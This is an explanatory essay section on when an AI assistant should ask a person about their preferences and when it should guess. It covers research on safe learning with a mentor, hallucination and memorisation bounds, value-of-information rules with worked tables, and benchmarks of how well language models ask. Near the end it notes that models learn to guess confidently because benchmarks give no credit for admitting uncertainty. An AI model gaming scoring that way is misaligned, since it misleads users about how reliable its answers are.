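In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that doesn't need a prior weight for every model. Its only aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. At each step it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. To succeed, the learner must get through every step safely, so one that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

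Plaut and colleagues assume that similar cases call for similar answers. Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $y$ in case $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action in that case. For some constant $L$,

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

If the learner reuses the mentor's answer from another case, the added risk is therefore at most $L$ times the distance between the two cases.

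This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps at which a learner asks its mentor for help falls towards zero, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible cases into sections and picks the right answer for each one independently, so knowing the answer for one section doesn't help with the others. Each wrong action carries only a small risk, but the learner takes so many that a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

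Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps spread evenly over them, and $L = 1$, with the whole range of cases one unit long. A wrong action adds an average risk of one in 40,000. A learner that has asked in only 1,000 sections and guesses in the rest has about one chance in 77,000 of getting through safely. Asking once in every section would have taken only 10,000 questions and made it as safe as the mentor. The theorem holds because the number of sections increases with the number of steps, so there are always new arbitrary details to learn.

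Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by limiting how varied the mentor's behaviour can be. In one version, the mentor's policy must belong to a known family with a finite VC dimension, and the cases must not be too concentrated in a few places. Their learner mostly follows a policy picked at random from the family, with better odds for policies that have matched the mentor's earlier answers, and it occasionally queries the mentor to update those odds. It also queries the mentor whenever the current case is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor gave the answer the learner is about to use. The updates keep mistakes rare, and the queries about unfamiliar cases limit the harm from each mistake.

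As the number of steps $T$ grows, the learner's extra risk compared with the mentor's goes to zero. The bound on the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $n$ is how many numbers it takes to describe a case. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Numbers describing each case | Questions in a million steps | Steps before the learner asks only 1% of the time |
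|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 720,000 | $10^{84}$ |
| 100 | 970,000 | $10^{804}$ |

These are upper bounds, so a real learner might need far fewer questions, as the travel agent's imitator did. But for anything as complicated as human life, the theorem doesn't guarantee that questions will become rare soon enough to be useful.

Without the assumption about similar cases, a single wrong answer could be fatal even in a case that looked familiar. The learner would have to match the mentor every time, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this can be impossible even when the mentor's policy comes from a family of finite VC dimension. The measure of similarity also has to reflect what matters to the person. Two biscuits may differ only by a trace of peanut, but someone with a severe allergy needs opposite answers about them.

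The learner in that model cares only about safety. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a learner that also seeks a high reward. In one example, the learner must choose between two untried actions, one of which permanently leads to high reward and the other to low reward. It can't find out which is which on its own without risking permanent loss. With a mentor and similar assumptions, both the number of questions and the gap between the learner's total reward and the mentor's grow more slowly than the number of steps, even if the learner never meets the same situation twice.

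### How fast people can answer

People take in information much faster than they can express it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that our senses gather about a billion bits per second, while our overall throughput is about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. A typist's choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard they press the key doesn't count.

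At 10 bits per second, the rule-follower could express all 10,200 bits in 17 minutes. Yes/no questions are much slower, because the person has to read and consider each one, and each answer provides at most one bit. If an answer takes 10 seconds, the person supplies at most 0.1 bits per second, a hundredth of the estimated capacity. Someone who spends five minutes a day could answer 30 questions a day, or about 11,000 a year.

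| What the learner asks about | Answers | Total time | At 30 answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, with ideal questions | 200 | 33 minutes | 1 week |
| The rule and every open case | 10,200 | 28 hours | 11 months |
| The same, if 10% of answers are wrong | at least 19,200 | 53 hours | 21 months |
| All million cases, one by one | 1,000,000 | 2,800 hours | 91 years |

Finding the rule cuts the time needed to answer the questions from a lifetime to less than a year. People who share a rule could also divide the 200 questions among themselves, and each person would then only have to answer questions about their own details.

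One answer in words can replace many yes-or-no answers. For example, "I'm a vegetarian" settles questions about many dishes on a menu at once, but no such sentence exists for the rule-follower's open cases.

Someone who produced 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day over 80 years would express about 17 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. At that rate, dictating the terabyte library in the highest LessWrong estimate would take about 500 lifetimes. But millions of people have already written down much of what such a library would contain, so nobody has to repeat it to a language model that has learned from their writing.

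### Asking only when a case comes up

Most of the million cases may never arise. Suppose that 20,000 do, and that they are a fair sample. About 1% of them, or 200, will be open cases, so a learner that waits for cases to arise will ask about 200 details instead of 10,000. If it needs another 200 questions to learn the rule, the total is 400, which would take a little over an hour to answer. Spread over fifty years, the 200 questions about details come to four a year. A machine that made the same decisions 100 times as fast would finish in six months and ask about only one detail a day.

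Waiting also helps when preferences drift, because an answer from years ago may no longer be true. But the learner has to recognise open cases as they arise. The imitator does this by detecting disagreement among its models, and the learner that avoids catastrophe does it partly by detecting that a case is unfamiliar.

The saving also depends on which cases come up. If half of the 20,000 were open cases, they would include all 10,000, and waiting would save no questions about the details.

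Waiting can save far more questions when the options are bundles. Someone with unrelated preferences about all billion combinations of 30 items might face only a few thousand of them in a lifetime, and a learner would need to ask about only those. This works if the machine judges only the options that arise. If it searches for the best combination, it has to consider all billion, which brings back the problem that Nisan and Segal describe.

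People also can't always answer when a case arises. Someone who is unconscious can't say whether they want life support, so a learner that hasn't asked them beforehand will have to guess.

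## When should a machine ask instead of guess?

A machine that guesses should be able to estimate how often it will be wrong. Research on why language models make things up gives a way to estimate this error rate for questions whose answers follow no pattern, and a similar estimate may work for preferences.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can compare two numbers it has never seen together, but no rule will tell it what a particular stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. (This is Adam Kalai, not the Gil Kalai who studied how many examples it takes to learn a ranking.)

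If an arbitrary fact is missing from the training data, a model can only guess or decline to answer. We can estimate how often this will happen by counting the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose each of $n$ examples independently states fact $i$ with probability $p_i$. Then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{number of facts seen exactly once}]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

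The right-hand side is also the chance that the last example states a fact that no other example states. So if 20% of the examples state a fact that appears only once, about 20% of the next examples will state a new fact.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a lower bound on errors. Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question has an answer nowhere else in the data, and let $|E|$ be the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. With probability at least 99%,

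$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they give a 30% chance of rain, and pretraining tends to make language models calibrated in a similar sense. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so if 20% of 100 million examples appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model must get about 18% of birthdays wrong. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure can avoid these errors, but it will no longer be calibrated to its training data.

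By analogy, a learner could estimate how often it will meet an unfamiliar preference. Suppose a household assistant has dealt with 2,000 questions about its owner's arbitrary tastes, and 300 of them concerned matters that have come up only once. About 15% of future questions of this sort will then concern something new. If each has ten equally likely answers, the assistant will guess wrong on 13.5% of all the questions, and if each has two, on 7.5%. (The theorem itself guarantees nothing for yes/no questions, because $2/|E|$ is then 2.)

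The analogy with birthdays isn't exact, because preferences change over time and on some matters a person has none. Most tastes also follow some pattern, so an assistant that knows a lot about other people should guess somewhat better than these figures imply. It can also ask its owner, whereas a model guessing a stranger's birthday can't ask the stranger.

### Remembering rare cases

Once the owner has answered, the assistant has to decide whether to store an answer it may never need again. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows why it usually should. A learner that has seen a case once can't tell whether similar cases will come up again fairly soon or are too rare to recur. To get the recurring ones right, it has to memorise every case it has seen only once.

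Feldman calculates the effect of not memorising rare examples when there are 50,000 kinds of case and each kind's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only example of their kind. With ten possible answers, a learner that doesn't memorise these will have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

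Memorising answers is less useful when they are unreliable. In Feldman's model, the extra error from ignoring an example seen only once is proportional to the gap between the probability that its recorded answer is right and the probability of the next most likely answer. If people answer a yes/no question wrongly 10% of the time, that gap is 80 percentage points, so a single answer is still well worth keeping. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments with images and text support the theory, but warns that memorising can make a model worse when many of its labels are wrong.

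Privacy protection lowers accuracy for the same reason. Feldman cites image classifiers that scored 92.8% on one test when trained normally and 82.7% when trained so that they couldn't memorise individual labels. An assistant that deletes its owner's unusual preferences will similarly have to ask about them again or get them wrong.

### Weighing the question against the mistake

Let $q$ be the chance that the machine's best guess is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the person's answer is sure to be right, the machine should ask when

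$$qL > c$$

If the answer is wrong with probability $e$, asking reduces the chance of a mistake from $q$ only to $e$, so the condition becomes $(q-e)L > c$. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a version of this for an assistant that has to work out whether its user's preferences have changed or someone has tampered with its memory.

The table applies the rule to a few invented cases. One point is the bother of answering a short question.

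| Decision | Chance of guessing wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss from guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch from the usual café | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | Guess |
| Lunch from a new café | 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 | Ask |
| Gift for a stranger | 80% | 15 | 12 | 20 | Guess |
| Whether to continue life support | 2% | 100,000 | 2,000 | 500 | Ask |

Someone who orders the same sandwich nine days out of ten probably doesn't want a machine to ask about it every day. But when they're at a new café and five choices are equally likely, asking is worth the interruption.

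Asking a stranger what they would like spoils the surprise, so it loses 20 points here. But the machine could ask the stranger's friend instead. If that loses 2 points and the friend is wrong half the time, it reduces the expected loss from a wrong choice by $(0.8-0.5) \times 15 = 4.5$ points. That is more than the 2 points lost by asking, so asking the friend is better than guessing.

A conversation about life support may be distressing, but a wrong guess is so much worse that the machine would have to be more than 99.5% sure of the person's wishes before guessing made sense. Even a model that predicted people's wishes with 98% accuracy should ask.

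Dong, Hu and colleagues had language models apply a more general form of the rule in *Value of Information* (2026). Before each question, the model estimates how likely each possible answer is and how good its best action would be after getting that answer. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. In one test, the model either guessed which of 100 animals someone had in mind, for a reward of 1, or diagnosed one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. With the same penalty per question in both tasks, it kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have made it stop.

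With a penalty of 0.05 per question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 using this method. The best alternative scored 3.65, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to the task. With a penalty of 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored zero. With accurate probabilities, the method should do at least as well on average as asking nothing, so the model's estimates of how much its questions would help were probably too high.

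### What the simple rule leaves out

A question that isn't worth asking for a single decision may be worth asking if the answer will help with many. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which asking about someone's preferred aeroplane seat carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each booking by 0.05. An assistant that considers only the current booking will never ask, however often the person flies. But over four bookings the answer brings a total gain of 0.20, which is more than the penalty, so the assistant should have asked.

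Wang and colleagues simulated users with 27 attributes, about half of them hidden, who gave an assistant a series of tasks such as booking travel and scheduling meetings. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the preferences that were worth learning and within the limits on asking were worth learning only because they would be used repeatedly. A rule that considered one task at a time learned 5.1% of these, while a method that estimated future use learned 80.3%. The second figure was probably too high, because a planner given every answer and every future task learned only 44.9%. Asking about everything did worse than asking nothing. Over the first ten tasks, the overall advantage of estimating future use over considering one task at a time was small enough to be due to chance.

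Because the answers get more use, questions about structure, such as whether someone eats meat, are often worth more than questions about detail.

The loss from a wrong guess also depends on whether anyone can undo it. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that its owner no longer wants some photographs, and that losing them by mistake would be a loss of 1,000 points. Deleting them without asking has an expected loss of 10 points, so the assistant should ask. Now suppose it can instead move them to a folder that empties after a month, and that having to recover them is a loss of 3 points. Even if the owner would overlook a mistake 5% of the time until it was too late, the expected loss is only about 0.5 points. A default that people can change later can therefore be better than either asking or acting permanently, provided they are likely to notice it.

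The machine may also misjudge whether a case is arbitrary. Suppose it thinks a rule applies and estimates a 1% chance of error. If there is a 10% chance that the rule leaves the case open, and the machine's guess would then be no better than a coin flip, the true chance of error is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 5.9\%$. If a wrong guess loses 20 points and asking loses 1, guessing loses 1.18 points on average, so asking is worthwhile.

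The size of the loss may also be uncertain, since nobody can reliably tell in advance which errors about values are disastrous. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the wrong sandwich would cause a severe allergic reaction, a loss of 10,000 points. The average loss from a wrong lunch rises from 5 points to 15, and the assistant should ask even at the usual café, at least until it has information about the owner's allergies.

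A rule that maximises the average benefit can also serve unusual people badly. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies a population of two groups with opposite tastes. Each person differs from their group on each preference with probability $p$. A person's utility is the number of preferences the machine guesses correctly without asking.

Suppose 90% of people belong to the larger group, there are ten preferences and $p$ is 0.1. A machine that asks nothing and always follows the majority gets an average utility of 8.2. Asking one question lowers the average to about 7.4, and asking two or more can't bring it above 8, so asking nothing is best on average. But this policy gives members of the larger group about nine of their ten preferences and members of the smaller group about one.

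If the groups are the same size, one question raises the average from 5 to about 7.4, because the answer helps to predict the other nine preferences. When $p$ is 0.4, the preferences are mostly arbitrary detail, and the same question lowers the average to about 4.7. Each answer is then little help in predicting the others, so asking is worthwhile only for preferences that matter more than the bother of a question.

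The researchers also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, subtracting the equivalent of 0.3 of a correct guess for each question asked. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. As they gave more weight to the people who fared worst, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

### When there is no settled preference

Someone who takes one of two identical tins of soup from a shelf has no reason to prefer it to the other. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking in 1977, as opposed to choosing, which people do for reasons. A machine that asks which tin they want only adds to their work, because neither answer can make them better off. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly treats a question as having no informational value if the answer won't change the machine's beliefs, what it may do or the value of its options.

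A machine usually can't be sure beforehand that someone is indifferent. If there is an 80% chance that a person doesn't care which mug they get, and the machine would guess right half the time when they do care, guessing has a 10% chance of causing a mistake that matters. If the machine asks, it should accept "I don't mind" as an answer and remember it. If people had to name a mug, the machine would record some random picks as preferences.

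The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some important choices also lack a settled answer, though for a different reason. Suppose someone could become a lawyer or a musician and, after much thought, considers neither career better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £1,000 a year for being a lawyer would make law the better choice, but often it wouldn't. Chang concludes that options can be on a par, a relation distinct from being better, worse or equal. The person can then commit to one career, and that commitment gives them a reason to prefer it.

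On this view, the person's answer is partly a decision and not just a report. A machine might predict correctly that they would choose music, but if it enrolled them at a conservatoire on that basis, it would have taken the decision for them. The person had no earlier preference for the guess to match, so $q$ measures only how well the machine predicts behaviour. Chang wants people to stay involved in such choices. Other philosophers explain the same cases by vagueness, or by ignorance of which option is better. If ignorance is the explanation, more information might settle the choice, but the machine would still need to know how much the person values what each career offers.

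Sometimes people can't answer because they don't yet understand the options. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its price, neckline and material. Nobody could answer every question straight away. People could state a preference 85% of the time after asking to see examples, and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

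Explaining the options can also influence the answer. A shopper who hears that a fabric is durable may choose differently from one who hears that it is stiff, just as an irrelevant number changed the prices that students would pay. The study didn't test whether a different explanation would have changed people's preferences. For an important choice, a machine could ask the same question twice, worded differently and some time apart. If the answers conflict, it shouldn't treat either as a settled preference, and it has more reason to choose a reversible option.

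### When the person can't be asked

The best time to ask about life support is usually before anyone needs it. The expected loss from not asking in advance also depends on the chance that the decision will arise when the person can't answer. If that chance is 5% and the machine would guess wrong 30% of the time, the expected loss is 1,500 points, three times the loss from having the conversation. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 300 points, which is less than the loss from having the conversation, so the machine can wait to ask.

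If nobody asked the patient, a relative can act as a proxy. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that proxies predicted patients' treatment choices correctly about 68% of the time. That is far from reliable, but could still be better than a default based on what most patients want. If 60% of similar patients would want treatment to stop, a default of stopping would be wrong 40% of the time. A default is most useful when nearly everyone agrees or when no proxy knows the patient well.

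Waiting can help if more evidence may turn up. Suppose a proxy who is right 68% of the time says to stop treatment. Stopping against the patient's wishes loses 100,000 points, and each week of unwanted treatment loses 1,000. Stopping immediately has an expected loss of 32,000 points, while waiting a week adds an expected loss of 680. Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of wrongly stopping by more than about 0.7 percentage points, which it could do if the family might find a letter or the patient might recover enough to speak. If there is nothing more to learn, waiting only prolongs treatment that the patient probably doesn't want.

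### How well language models ask

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models can often uncover a hidden preference through conversation, but are poor at judging when they need to. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users up to three hidden preferences and had four small models question them. Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. With three preferences, the models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20–50% on shopping.

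The order of the questions made a difference. One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, first asked about regional dishes and festivals, and only asked about dietary restrictions in its fifth. Models also satisfied users more easily when the users could comment on drafts, which is another advantage of a guess that people can correct. For text summaries, comments raised the success rate from 64–80% to 80–100%.

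Trying to personalise an answer can make it worse. *PrefDisco* (2025) tested 21 models on ten tasks and found that 29.0% of simple attempts at personalisation fitted the user's preferences less well than a generic answer did.

Saracay and colleagues tested five models as shopping assistants for simulated users who couldn't state all their preferences at first. Given the full list of preferences, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to learn them in conversation, the user ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model brought out more than 54% of the users' preferences or exceeded 56% accuracy for any type of product. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they never volunteered the technical explanations that some preferences required. The simulated users' preferences were fixed from the start, so the test measures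 how well models uncover preferences, not whether they influence them.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested the decision to ask more directly, though with programming and database tasks instead of personal tastes. They removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each task and let the models ask for them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 91% of the time with full information but just under 40% when it had to decide what to ask. It found 61% of the gaps, and about half of its questions were relevant. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found only 23%. On the programming tasks, even the best model succeeded only about a tenth of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

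Models may guess partly because of how developers score them. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model trained to do well on them learns to guess. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

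Training can also improve a model's judgement about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for identifying missing information without asking irrelevant questions. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on one kind of task also helped with the other.
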